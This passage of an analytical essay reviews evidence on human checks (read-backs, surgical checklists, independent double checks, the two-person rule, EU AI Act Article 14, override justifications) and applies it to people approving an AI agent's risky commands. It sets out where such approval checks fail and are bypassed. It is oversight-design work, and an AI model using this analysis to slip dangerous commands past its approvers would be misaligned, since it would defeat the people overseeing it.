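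At an approval prompt, the roles are reversed. The agent proposes a command and the user has to understand it. Suppose the agent has selected the right accounts to delete, but the user thinks it is working on a test copy when it is connected to the live database. Another summary from the agent may not expose her mistake, particularly if it leaves out the database's name. She would have to state what she expects, such as "this deletes closed accounts from the test copy", and that statement would have to be checked against the real target. Software that reads the address from the active connection would do this better than the agent, which may share her mistake.

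If the law requires the company to keep closed accounts for ten years, neither restatement helps, because the user and the agent would agree on a deletion that should not happen.

The timing of the restatement also matters. Grigorev's agent could have restated his request correctly without exposing the danger, which arose only later, with the old state file. To expose it, he would have had to state what he expected `terraform destroy` to delete just before approving it, and software would have had to compare his statement with Terraform's list.

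Asking for such a sentence at every prompt might be worthwhile only where dangerous commands are fairly common. Suppose each restatement takes 12.8 seconds, like the laboratory read-backs, and a missed deletion takes 24 hours to repair. With 2 dangerous commands in 1,000 prompts, the restatements would have to catch roughly 7% of the dangerous commands to break even, ignoring needless refusals. With 2 in 100,000, they would take more time than they saved even if they caught every one.

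Having the agent restate each request takes fewer read-backs than having it restate each command, since one request can lead to dozens of commands. But the user, like an air traffic controller, must then listen for rare errors, often while thinking about something else. Controllers train for that job, and in the busiest periods they still fail to correct most of the wrong numbers read back to them.

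## Challenge and response, and confirmation by a second person

In challenge and response, the pilot is supposed to look at an instrument before answering, so the check can add information from outside the conversation. A controller listening to a read-back only compares the pilot's words with the original instruction.

### Why the answer should be a reading

Airline pilots usually set the controls first and then use a checklist to find anything they forgot. One pilot reads out "landing gear". The other looks at the three lamps that show whether each leg has locked, and answers "down, three green". At "altimeters", both pilots read out the air pressure they have set. If one says 1013 and the other 1003, they have found an error that either might have missed alone.

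A responder can say "checked" without looking, and the challenger can't tell from that answer whether the setting is right. Stating the actual reading is better because a colleague can notice if it is wrong. But pilots can also say "three green" for the landing gear lights out of habit, since that is the answer on almost every flight. An altimeter setting is harder to guess because it changes with the weather. A good challenge therefore has an answer that varies from one occasion to the next.

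Surgical teams do a similar check, called a time-out, just before the first cut. It is one of three stops in the World Health Organization's 19-item Surgical Safety Checklist. The others come before anaesthesia and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. At the time-out, the team makes sure everyone has given their name and role, then confirms aloud the patient's identity, the site and the procedure. The surgeon describes the critical steps and the expected blood loss. The team also confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour and that the right scans are on display.

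A team can "confirm" most items on the surgical checklist just by saying yes. Ghanmi, Bondok and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimizing Teamwork in the Operating Room* that the checklist often doesn't specify who should answer each item. One confident person can then answer for everyone. To have people check the answer rather than just agree, a team could ask "Which side?" and have one person answer from the consent form and another from the scan.

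### Three studies of the surgical checklist

The checklist spread quickly after a study in eight hospitals, in cities from Toronto to Ifakara, Tanzania. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell by almost half.

The Canadian province of Ontario told its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and nearly all of them adopted one between 2008 and 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they adopted a checklist. It found no significant fall in deaths or complications.

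Neither study had a randomised control group. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) came closer, because five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals began using the checklist one after another, in an order the researchers drew at random.

| Study | Operations before and after | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
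| Haynes and colleagues, 8 hospitals | 3,733 and 3,955 | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues, 101 hospitals | 109,341 and 106,370 | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues, 2 hospitals | 2,212 and 2,263 | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% to 11.5% |

The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario. The confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which rules out anything like the halving in the eight-hospital study but fits well with a reduction of about a tenth. If the observed difference were real, it would mean roughly 64 fewer deaths in three months.

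In *When checklists work and when they don't*, Atul Gawande calls the Ontario study underpowered, meaning too small to detect the effect. Gawande helped develop the checklist and was one of Haynes's co-authors. Urbach and colleagues say 200,000 operations were enough. That was enough operations to detect a halving of deaths, but not to confirm a fall of a tenth.

Gawande attributes the weak result mainly to teams not using the checklist properly, which he thinks was probably common. Ontario's hospitals reported their own compliance, mostly at 99% or 100%, and the province did not require team training. Gawande compares this to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug. He reports that American veterans' hospitals that trained their teams for a day cut deaths by 18% compared with other hospitals.

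Ontario also had less room to improve, because its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the rate in Haynes's hospitals after it. About three fifths of Ontario's operations were day cases, and a fifth were eye operations, where deaths are very rare.

A third possibility is that the early studies exaggerated the benefit. Urbach and colleagues, responding to their critics in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), note that teams tend to skip the checklist in emergencies. If researchers count only operations with a completed checklist, the "after" group excludes many of the patients most likely to die.

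This bias was small in the Norwegian trial. The main comparison leaves out 820 operations in which teams used only part of the checklist or none of it. When Haugen and colleagues included those operations, the fall in complications was 7.5 percentage points instead of 8.4. The trial therefore remains good evidence that a checklist can reduce complications. However, it covered only two hospitals, and the share of orthopaedic operations rose from 33% to 55% after the checklist was introduced, which the researchers adjusted for, though such adjustments are never perfect.

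Results from individual hospitals suggest how the checklist helped. At one hospital in Haynes's study, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist seems to have reminded teams of a step they often left out. At another hospital, teams already did almost everything on the researchers' list of six safety steps, and this hardly changed, but complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork might explain that drop, as might chance or the Hawthorne effect, in which people work more carefully because they know someone is studying them.

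These studies therefore support checklists most strongly as a way to prevent lapses, especially where people often forget a step. The studies provide little evidence about whether a spoken check catches a wrong target, because operations on the wrong part of the body are far too rare to affect the totals.

### A knife check that the whole team passed

In 2006 the neurosurgery department in Newcastle upon Tyne, in England, learned that its surgeons had operated on the wrong side six times. *Side errors in neurosurgery and human factors training* (Mitchell and Dale, 2015) describes the "knife check" the department then introduced, a spoken challenge and response just before the surgeon received the scalpel. At least two people had to confirm that the scans, the consent form and the patient agreed on name, date of birth, site and side. Scrub nurses had instructions not to hand over the scalpel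 until they were satisfied. Within two weeks every team was doing the check.

Eighteen months later, a man was due to have a tumour removed from the left side of the back of his head. A registrar, a surgeon still in training, positioned him face down for an operation on the right. The consultant in charge, who was also dealing with an emergency in another theatre, came in to check the positioning but did not notice the mistake.

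The team then did the knife check, in which the anaesthetist, the scrub nurse and the registrar agreed that the operation was on the left and that the left side was ready. They had actually prepared the right side. The registrar had cut through the skin and begun on the muscle when the consultant came back, looked at the scans and stopped the operation.

Both the registrar and the scrub nurse normally had to stop and think to tell left from right, which is even harder when the patient is lying face down. The anaesthetist had read the name and date of birth from the consent form but was standing at the patient's feet and could not see the site. The team had also asked leading questions, such as "Is it the left side?" instead of "Which side is it?" Much of the department had the same habit.

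Three people took part in this check, but only two could see where the surgeon was about to cut, and both were prone to the same confusion. Their agreement therefore added very little to what one of them already believed. "Left" was the correct side for the operation, but they wrongly thought that the side in front of them was the left. An open question might have made them think harder, but they could easily have answered "left" to that too. The consultant, who had missed the error when he checked the positioning, found it when he checked the scans.

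After this error, all 125 members of the theatre staff took a one-day course run by a company of current and former airline pilots, and the department ruled out leading questions. Over the next 82 months, it recorded no wrong-side errors in roughly 21,000 operations where one was possible.

That is a good record, but it doesn't show that the training worked. The department had one such error in the 100 months after it introduced the knife check. If the risk had stayed the same, there would still have been an 18% chance of that error falling in the first 18 months. The earlier improvement, from six errors in a year to one in 18 months, is more convincing, though the department introduced the check after an unusually bad year. Dale also works for the company that ran the course. Mitchell and Dale themselves call the evidence for such training soft.

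### Two checks, or one check by two people

Several people took part in the knife check, but together they made only one comparison. In an independent double check, the second person works out the answer without knowing what the first person found. If the first person instead says "this is 5 mg of morphine, can you check it?", which researchers call a primed check, the second is likely to see 5 mg.

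Suppose one person catches a share *c* of dangerous actions. If a second person is equally good and the two tend to miss different things, together they catch

1 − (1 − *c*)².

If two people each catch half of the errors, and their mistakes are independent, they will catch three quarters between them. If they always miss the same errors, the second person adds nothing. The same calculation applies to false refusals. If either person can stop an action, and each independently refuses 1% of acceptable actions, the pair will refuse almost 2%.

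*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In two-hour simulations, pairs of nurses gave medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes using independent double checks. Nurses checking alone found 66.3% of the errors. If two nurses' misses had been unrelated, they should have found about 89% with double checks. They found 77.7%, which is about half the expected improvement over single checks.

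Some errors are probably hard for everyone to spot. The trial also showed signs of social loafing, in which people make less effort because someone else is doing the same job. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Double checking brought no significant improvement for this group, while experienced nurses improved from 63.2% to 82.5%. It added about five minutes for each set of medicines.

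In *The effect of independent double check on prevention of human error* (2018), Masuda, Nakamura and colleagues tested independence more directly at Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute. Students searched screens of 160 Japanese characters for four target characters and clicked on each one they found. The same student or another one then searched the screens again. In some cases the first clicks stayed visible in red, and in others the software erased them.

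People missed fewer targets with every kind of double check than with a single check. When the red marks stayed visible, two people missed fewer targets than one person searching twice. Hiding the marks clearly helped people who checked their own work, and they then did about as well as a pair. The experiment did not show a clear benefit from hiding the marks for pairs. When students knew that somebody would check after them, they missed about as many targets on the first search as they did otherwise, so they showed no sign of the loafing found among the nurses.

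People may have done worse with their own marks in view partly because they hurried. They finished the second search faster than people who searched only once. However, the task was purely visual. People only had to see whether a character was there, so they couldn't misunderstand it in the way the Newcastle team misunderstood which side was left.

Hospitals often require double checks, but the checks are seldom independent. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues, 2021) covers 5,140 doses that observers watched nurses give at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of them. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of these (1%), a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%), and an incomplete check or none for the other 231.

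Double checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors where the rules required it. This provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because there were only 36. It is also a weak test of primed checks, since the comparison group was small and the estimate is compatible with anything from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per thousand doses, which is a lot of nursing time for an uncertain benefit.

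Westbrook and colleagues found that when double checking was optional, nurses did it for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses may ask for a second check because something seems odd, and may therefore look more carefully. Those who ask may also be more careful in general. The study was observational, so it cannot separate these explanations.

Nagoya University Hospital in Japan found a similar problem in its own procedure. Akiko Minoda, who worked on patient safety there, reports that what the hospital had long called a double check was a single check done by two people. Staff often proposed more double checking after an incident, and errors still got through. The hospital switched to a method in which two people make the comparison one after the other. Five months later, 87% of those interviewed said they knew and used the new method. A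 later survey of deputy head nurses put actual use at around 45%, after changes to the computer system had disrupted the routine.

### The two-person rule and Article 14

Armed forces require two people for a different reason. Under the American military's two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know enough to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step. In a missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the locks are too far apart for one person to reach both.

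This protects mainly against a violation by one person, such as an officer who decides to launch without orders. The second officer can prevent the launch by refusing to take part, even without knowing anything the first doesn't. The rule is much weaker against a shared mistake, because two officers who believe a false order is genuine will both turn their keys. Launch crews therefore also check the order against codes they keep locked away, which are a separate source of information, as the scans were in Newcastle.

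A company can apply the same principle by requiring a colleague's confirmation before an employee switches off an AI safeguard. This would help against someone who wanted to avoid the rules, as long as the colleague felt free to refuse. It would be less effective when an honest employee had misunderstood the situation and explained it convincingly to the colleague.

The European Union's AI Act includes a two-person requirement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reproduces Article 14, on human oversight of high-risk systems. Paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera with one in a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

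The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are some of the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

The rule does not apply yet. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a National Law Review article from July 2026. The earlier date covers the category that includes biometric identification.

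The word "separately" suggests independent checks, but the paragraph does not forbid the second person from seeing the first one's verdict. Both people will usually have seen the match the system proposed, so it may influence both their judgments. Another paragraph of the article requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but people can know about a bias and still have it.

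Langer and colleagues describe two ways of testing whether an organisation complies with Article 14. An auditor can use a checklist, which is cheap but may not show whether the oversight works, or run experiments, which are expensive and whose results may not apply elsewhere. For paragraph 5, an auditor with a checklist might check that the log contains two names. An experimenter would have to include some false matches to learn whether the second person catches them.

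### When a second approver adds information

A user who approves an AI agent's command is already a second checker, but one primed by seeing the agent's answer first. A colleague who looks at the same prompt and hears the user say "I think this is fine" is primed by the user's view as well as the agent's. A colleague who heard Grigorev's explanation of `terraform destroy` might well have agreed with it, but one who opened the state file first could have found the live site there.

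A second approver is therefore most useful with a different source of information, or at least a different question to answer. Masuda and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Shimakura and Tanaka. When everyone checked the same details on envelopes, groups of three or more found a smaller share of errors than pairs did. When people sorting bottles each checked something different, such as the label or the size, larger groups found more. Shimakura and Tanaka did not test these differences statistically, but the pattern makes sense, because someone who is the only person checking the label can't assume that a colleague has done it.

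For a risky command, the user could check that it does what the task requires while a colleague checks which system it will affect and whether a backup exists. Each would record their findings before seeing the other's. If both just click "approve" on the same summary, they share responsibility but add little information, and each may assume the other has read it. Recording who checked what may discourage this, since each person would be accountable for their own checks.

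A second person of the same ability would raise the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's study to about 25% if the two tended to miss different commands. The pair would probably catch fewer than that, because both would be reading the same prompt.

Second approvals also take up a colleague's time. In the earlier example, 2 in 1,000 commands are dangerous and each one missed takes 24 hours to repair. Suppose the user catches one of the two. If a colleague catches a third of what the user misses, as the second nurse did in the 2026 trial, the second approval saves an average of 8 hours of repair per 1,000 commands. It therefore saves time overall only if it takes the colleague less than about 29 seconds per command, including the interruption, and that is hardly enough time to open a state file. If 2 in 100 commands are dangerous and the user again catches half, the limit rises to nearly five minutes.

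Many developers work alone, as Grigorev did. Masuda's results suggest that they could check their own work twice, as long as they cannot see their first answer the second time. This should help them catch a detail they overlooked, such as one wrong name in a long list. It is unlikely to help when they have misunderstood the situation, because they will bring the same false belief to both checks.

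## Writing down a reason before an override

A stated justification is a reason that a person must give before an override takes effect. Someone working alone can give one, and other people can read it afterwards.

Requiring people to write down a reason before an override could reduce errors by making them think, by exposing their decisions to others, or by making overrides tiresome. Someone who tries to write down why a deletion is safe may realise that they don't know. Someone who expects a manager to read the reason may avoid doing anything that is hard to defend. A busy person may drop a doubtful request just to avoid typing.

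These explanations lead to different predictions. If the benefit comes from thinking, even a private note should help, and it should stop bad overrides more often than good ones. If it comes from being observed, people should make better decisions even when they write nothing, as long as others can see those decisions. If it comes from effort, any tedious step should work, and it should discourage sound overrides as well as unsound ones.

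### When expecting to explain a decision helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They concluded that people think more self-critically if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain it. This works best when the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how people reached their decision. It also helps if people don't know the audience's views, because otherwise they tend to say what the audience wants to hear.

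People tend to defend decisions they have already made, which is a problem for a reason box that opens only after the user has clicked "approve". The timing may matter less once users have seen the box a few times and know to expect it.

According to Lerner and Tetlock, accountability mainly corrects errors caused by carelessness. It doesn't supply missing knowledge, and it can lead people to give weight to irrelevant details.

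*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested the idea on students doing a simulated flying task with a computer aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying too much on the aid. The students had other instruments to check it against, so extra care could help them catch its mistakes. They took part only briefly, though, and a developer who writes reasons for months without anyone asking about them will probably stop expecting to answer for them.

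### The antibiotic trial

The best-known test of requiring people to give a reason in everyday work involved clinicians who prescribed antibiotics for colds and other infections that antibiotics don't cure. Meeker and colleagues (2016) ran an 18-month randomised trial with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, reported in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*.

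In some practices, an alert asked clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic for such an infection to type a reason, which colleagues could see in the patient's record. If the clinician left the box empty, the record would state that there was no justification. A clinician who cancelled the prescription didn't have to give a reason, and no such statement was added to the record.

The other two measures were an alert that suggested different treatments and monthly emails that compared each clinician with the colleagues who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics. A practice could have any combination of the three, or none. Everyone, including the control group, received education about the guidelines.

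| Measure | Inappropriate prescribing at the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education only (controls) | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Required reason | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Comparison with colleagues | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

Unnecessary antibiotic prescribing fell by 18 percentage points among clinicians who had to give a reason and by 11 points among the controls. The estimated effect of the requirement is therefore 7 fewer unnecessary prescriptions per hundred visits, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 9. That is a substantial improvement from adding a text box. About three fifths of the 18-point fall would probably have happened anyway, perhaps because clinicians were already prescribing fewer antibiotics or because they knew that researchers were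 tracking their prescriptions.

The two estimates are only 2 points apart and their confidence intervals largely overlap, so they don't show that asking for a reason worked and suggesting alternatives didn't. Part of the benefit may have come from the interruption, or from the guideline reminder that accompanied the request for a reason.

An earlier pilot at a single Chicago clinic was inconclusive. Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, randomly assigned 28 clinicians to combinations of the same three measures, and half of the clinicians had to give reasons. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% overall. It also fell among the four clinicians who had none of the measures, from 12.3% to 3.4%.

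The odds of an inappropriate prescription were almost the same with the required reason as without it, but the confidence interval ran from less than half the odds to more than double. Clinicians wrote only 46 such prescriptions in the year, so the pilot could easily have missed a real effect. Persell and colleagues suspect that the clinicians changed because they knew someone was studying them, or because those in the same clinic influenced one another.

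Linder and colleagues (2017) followed the clinicians from the larger trial for a year after the alerts and emails stopped. According to *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, an article from the infectious disease research centre CIDRAP, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% among clinicians who had been required to give reasons, while it fell from 14.2% to 11.8% among the controls. The two groups no longer differed significantly. Clinicians who had received the emails still did better than the controls, although their rate also rose, from 4.8% to 6.3%.

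The requirement therefore seems to have worked mainly while it was in place. This doesn't show whether it worked by making people think, worry about colleagues or type, because removing the box ends all three effects. In USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*, Linder suggests that clinics might keep such measures permanently.

The clinicians in these trials had been taught the guidelines, so ignorance was probably not the main reason they prescribed unnecessarily. Many of these prescriptions were more like violations than mistakes, perhaps written to satisfy a patient. Concern for one's reputation can discourage violations, but it is less likely to help an approver who mistakenly believes that a command will delete only a test copy.

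### Exposure, effort and thought

Clinicians can also make a public commitment without having to justify each prescription. In *Nudging Guideline-Concordant Antibiotic Prescribing* (2014), Meeker, Knight and colleagues tested this with 14 clinicians in Los Angeles. For 12 weeks, seven of them displayed a large signed letter in their examination rooms. Each letter included the clinician's photograph and a promise to avoid antibiotics likely to do more harm than good.

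Inappropriate prescribing fell from about 43% to 34% among clinicians with the poster and rose from about 43% to 53% in the control group. After adjustment, the difference was 19.7 percentage points. The poster added no work to writing a prescription, so extra effort can't explain the difference. But the groups were very small, and half of the difference came from the increase in the control group. Patients could also read the posters, and some may have stopped asking for antibiotics.

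A larger trial required reasons for some decisions but not others. Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, assigned 60 American primary care practices to education alone or to education plus alerts about three kinds of unnecessary care. The alerts prompted clinicians to record a justification if they went ahead with prostate cancer tests in men over 75 or urine tests without a specific reason in older women. The alert for overtreatment of diabetes only gave a warning.

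After 18 months, compared with education alone, the alerts had reduced prostate tests by 8.7 per 100 patients, unexplained urine tests by 5.5, and diabetes overtreatment by only 1.4. We would expect this pattern if asking for a reason helped, but it may simply be easier to skip a test than to change a treatment a patient is already taking. Persell and colleagues point out that their trial can't separate the effect of an alert from the effect of its particular wording and features.

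The results are less impressive than they first appear, for two reasons. The researchers estimate that the rate of prostate tests hardly changed in practices with the alerts, and that the difference arose because the rate increased by 8.2 per 100 in the other practices. Clinicians could also reduce the number of *unexplained* urine tests just by recording a symptom. Urinalyses of all kinds fell by only 1.0 per 100 older women, so some of the improvement was probably better paperwork. An AI company that counted overrides without a stated reason could likewise mistake better paperwork for fewer overrides.

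Requiring clinicians to type a reason had an uncertain benefit in a trial on opioids, strong painkillers that can cause addiction. *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid Prescribing* (Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues, 2022) covered 22,616 patients with acute pain at 48 practices. All clinicians saw a guideline when they prescribed an opioid to a patient who had not had one in the past year, and some also had to type a reason for the prescription. The requirement was associated with 26% lower odds of a prescription, but the result was compatible with anything from 54% lower odds to 18% higher.

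This version of the requirement was weaker in one respect, because leaving the box empty did not produce a note that the clinician had given no justification. The groups that managed the record systems had asked for this, and it may have reduced the pressure to give a good reason or cancel. The trial also had much less room for improvement than its designers had expected, because clinicians prescribed opioids at only 3.1% of visits, not the 20% the designers had planned for.

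Monthly comparison emails appeared to work better, with 40% lower odds of a prescription, but the estimated difference was already 40% before the first emails went out. Those practices probably prescribed fewer opioids from the start, unless clinicians changed because they knew the emails were coming. Kraemer and colleagues could not get accurate data from before the trial to check this, so their estimate for required reasons could also be too high or too low.

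The posters therefore provide some separate evidence, though not much, for the effect of exposure. None of these trials compared a reason that colleagues could read with one that nobody would see, which would be the simplest way to test whether writing itself improves the decision.

### What people write in the box

The reasons are often poor. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* covers 560 reasons that 50 primary care clinicians in Chicago typed in three pilot projects. They averaged 28.7 characters. Some clinicians gave useful details, such as which treatments a patient had already tried. Others wrote only "anxiety", "discussed" or some version of "benefits outweigh risk". In about a third of cases, clinicians wrote nothing and let the record show that they had given no justification.

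Three physicians judged whether each reason showed that the decision was appropriate. For 65% of the reasons, they couldn't tell. A colleague who read only the reason would therefore usually have been unable to judge the decision. The 65% is not a measure of how many decisions were doubtful, because the physicians saw only the text in the box and not the rest of the patient's record.

Such reasons also give an incomplete picture of whether the requirement works, because they come only from clinicians who went ahead with the override. A clinician who starts to write a reason, has second thoughts and cancels the order leaves no reason on record.

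People enter worse reasons when alerts are constant. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.4 million drug alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Doctors overrode 95% of them. For inpatients, the software produced more than three alerts for every medicine ordered. Almost 80% of all alerts warned of a duplicate drug, and a doctor could set off several just by combining tablets of different strengths for one dose.

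Doctors had to choose a reason from a menu. In 38% of overrides they chose the option indicating that no reason had been selected, and in another 43% they chose "Physician Approved Override", which only restates what happened. They entered free text in fewer than one in 200 overrides, and about two thirds of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

Yet most of the overrides seem to have been sound. Two pharmacists reviewed a sample of 307 and judged 79% appropriate. The inappropriate ones were concentrated in allergy warnings. For alerts about newly recorded drug allergies, the pharmacists judged only 16 of 37 overrides appropriate. A manager who read "Physician Approved Override" beside each of those 37 could not have told which were appropriate.

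Even a specific reason can be inaccurate. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a paper on blood pressure treatment for people with kidney disease, clinicians overrode about 60% of alerts. They most often chose the reason that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement. That promise is easy to select from a menu, but it is more useful than "anxiety" because the clinic can check the record for a second measurement.

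### Complaints that reveal faulty alerts

Even an angry override comment can be useful if it shows that the safeguard is wrong. Researchers at Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group, noticed this by accident when a student reading override comments found five malfunctioning alerts, according to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*.

In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) took 120 alert rules that had each drawn at least ten comments and read a sample of the comments on each. They classed 62 as broken and another 13 as working but in need of improvement. The broken rules made up about a quarter of all active rules in the system, a share they describe as much higher than they expected.

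They also tested quicker ways to find the broken rules. Ranking rules by the number of comments worked no better than chance. Ranking them by how often the comments contained words from a list of irritable expressions worked much better, and 16 of the top 20 rules were broken. An alert can attract many comments because it fires often, whereas annoyance suggests that it fires when it shouldn't.

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives an example of such a fault. An alert intended for staff admitting patients to hospital also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record. The clinician had no good reason to give, because the question did not apply to them.

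Companies could use override reasons in the same way to find AI safeguards that stop acceptable actions. If developers keep writing that a blocked folder contains only temporary files, the rule probably needs an exception. Adding one reduces false refusals and the temptation to switch the safeguard off. This helps even if giving a reason doesn't change anyone's decision, but somebody has to read the comments. People can also complain more easily in free text than in a menu that offers only respectable reasons.

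### Judges who depart from risk scores

Some courts require judges to give a reason when they disagree with an algorithm. Since 2011, judges in Kentucky have had to consider a score that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime before trial. The law made release without a cash payment the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges could still require a payment, but they had to give a reason.

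Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges changed how they set bail after the reform, but the share of defendants they released rose only slightly. Even that change faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Having to give a reason did not stop them from departing from the score, perhaps because a reason such as the seriousness of the charge is nearly always available.

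In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Alex Albright (2019) found that judges were more likely to depart from the default for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate score. Judges know things about a case that the score leaves out, so this doesn't prove discrimination in any single decision. But it suggests that people can write an acceptable reason for each override while their overrides as a whole follow an unfair pattern, which can be seen only by comparing the decisions.

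In later work, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that lenient recommendations made judges more lenient in borderline cases. One explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge's reputation. If a judge follows a recommendation to release someone who then commits a violent crime, the judge can point to the recommendation, but a judge who ignored it would take the blame alone. A recommendation can therefore change a judge's decision without changing the judge's view of the defendant.

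Judges in Kentucky often ignored the recommendations but were also influenced by them. These findings are compatible because judges who felt strongly about a case could write a reason for an override, while undecided judges had an incentive to accept the default.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) criticises the wider practice of relying on people to correct such systems. Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that people usually can't do the job these policies give them. They have trouble telling when an algorithm is wrong, and they may reject good advice along with bad. Green also argues that the presence of a human makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and shifts the blame from the officials who chose it to the people who work with it.

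Green proposes making agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. They would have to show that it suits the task and give evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public could review their case. By this standard, a company that defends an AI agent by requiring a typed reason for every risky command would first have to show that people catch more dangerous commands when they type reasons.

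This is a reasonable demand, but Green's argument doesn't show that human oversight must fail. The antibiotic trial is evidence that a small change to a form can alter what professionals do, but those clinicians had a clear guideline to follow. Green's argument is most convincing where people must judge, case by case, whether an algorithm that is usually right has made an error.

### Reasons only for disagreement

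A rule that requires reasons only from people who disagree with an AI system makes agreement easier. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability *p* that the system's recommendation is wrong. Accepting a wrong recommendation costs *L*, rejecting a right one costs *d*, and writing a reason costs *k*. If only rejections need a reason, a reviewer who wants to keep these costs down will reject the recommendation when

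*p* > (*d* + *k*) / (*L* + *d*).

Suppose accepting a wrong recommendation wastes an hour, needlessly rejecting a correct one wastes a minute, and writing a reason takes half a minute. If neither choice requires a reason, the reviewer should reject whenever the chance of an error is above 1.6%. The threshold rises to 2.5% if only rejections require a reason and falls to 0.8% if only acceptances do. If both require one, it stays at 1.6%.

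Embarrassment can discourage overrides much more than half a minute of typing, which makes only a modest difference. If a reviewer would give up ten minutes to avoid defending a rejection to a manager, the threshold for rejecting a recommendation rises to 18%, so the reviewer would accept one with a one-in-six chance of being wrong. The effect should be strongest in an organisation that is openly enthusiastic about its AI system, because reviewers there know what their audience wants to hear. Lerner and Tetlock warn about this situation.

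When an AI agent needs approval for a command, requiring the user to explain one choice gives them an incentive to make the other. Requiring a reason for approval encourages refusal, which may be desirable if a safeguard has already paused the command as risky. Software can encourage approval without a formal rule, for example if approving takes one keystroke while refusing means typing instructions about what the agent should do instead.

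Requiring a reason for both choices removes the bias but adds work. It would be simpler to require no reason for most commands and to ask for one only when someone wants to let a held command through.

### "Needed for task"

Suppose an agent is freeing up space on a company's server and issues a command to delete a folder called `exports-2019`. Because nobody can undo the deletion, the safeguard holds the command and prompts the user for a reason. The user types "needed for task".

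This may well be true, but it would be just as true of nearly every command the agent proposes, including a disastrous one, so it can't help anyone tell which commands are safe. It also takes no thought to write. At 15 characters, it is about half as long as the average reason from the Chicago clinicians.

The form could instead ask what the action will do, what the worst effect would be and what evidence shows it is safe. The user might write: "This will delete 212 invoices. At worst, we lose the only copies. I opened the archive today and all 212 are there."

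To write the last sentence honestly, the user has to open the archive. If it contains only 180 invoices, the user will find the error before deleting anything. The sentence would help mainly by getting the user to look. A colleague can also check the number later, whereas "needed for task" could hardly turn out to be false.

The longer reason can still fail if the user copies the number from the prompt without opening anything. Having software count the archived files could prevent this. A harder problem arises if the "archive" is only a shortcut to `exports-2019`. The user would see all 212 invoices there, write an honest and specific reason, and delete the only copies. The form would need to show where the archived files are stored.

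Users could also ask the agent to write the reason for them. They would then lose any benefit that writing has for their own thinking, and a colleague might find the agent's fluent answer more convincing than "needed for task" even if the answer is wrong.

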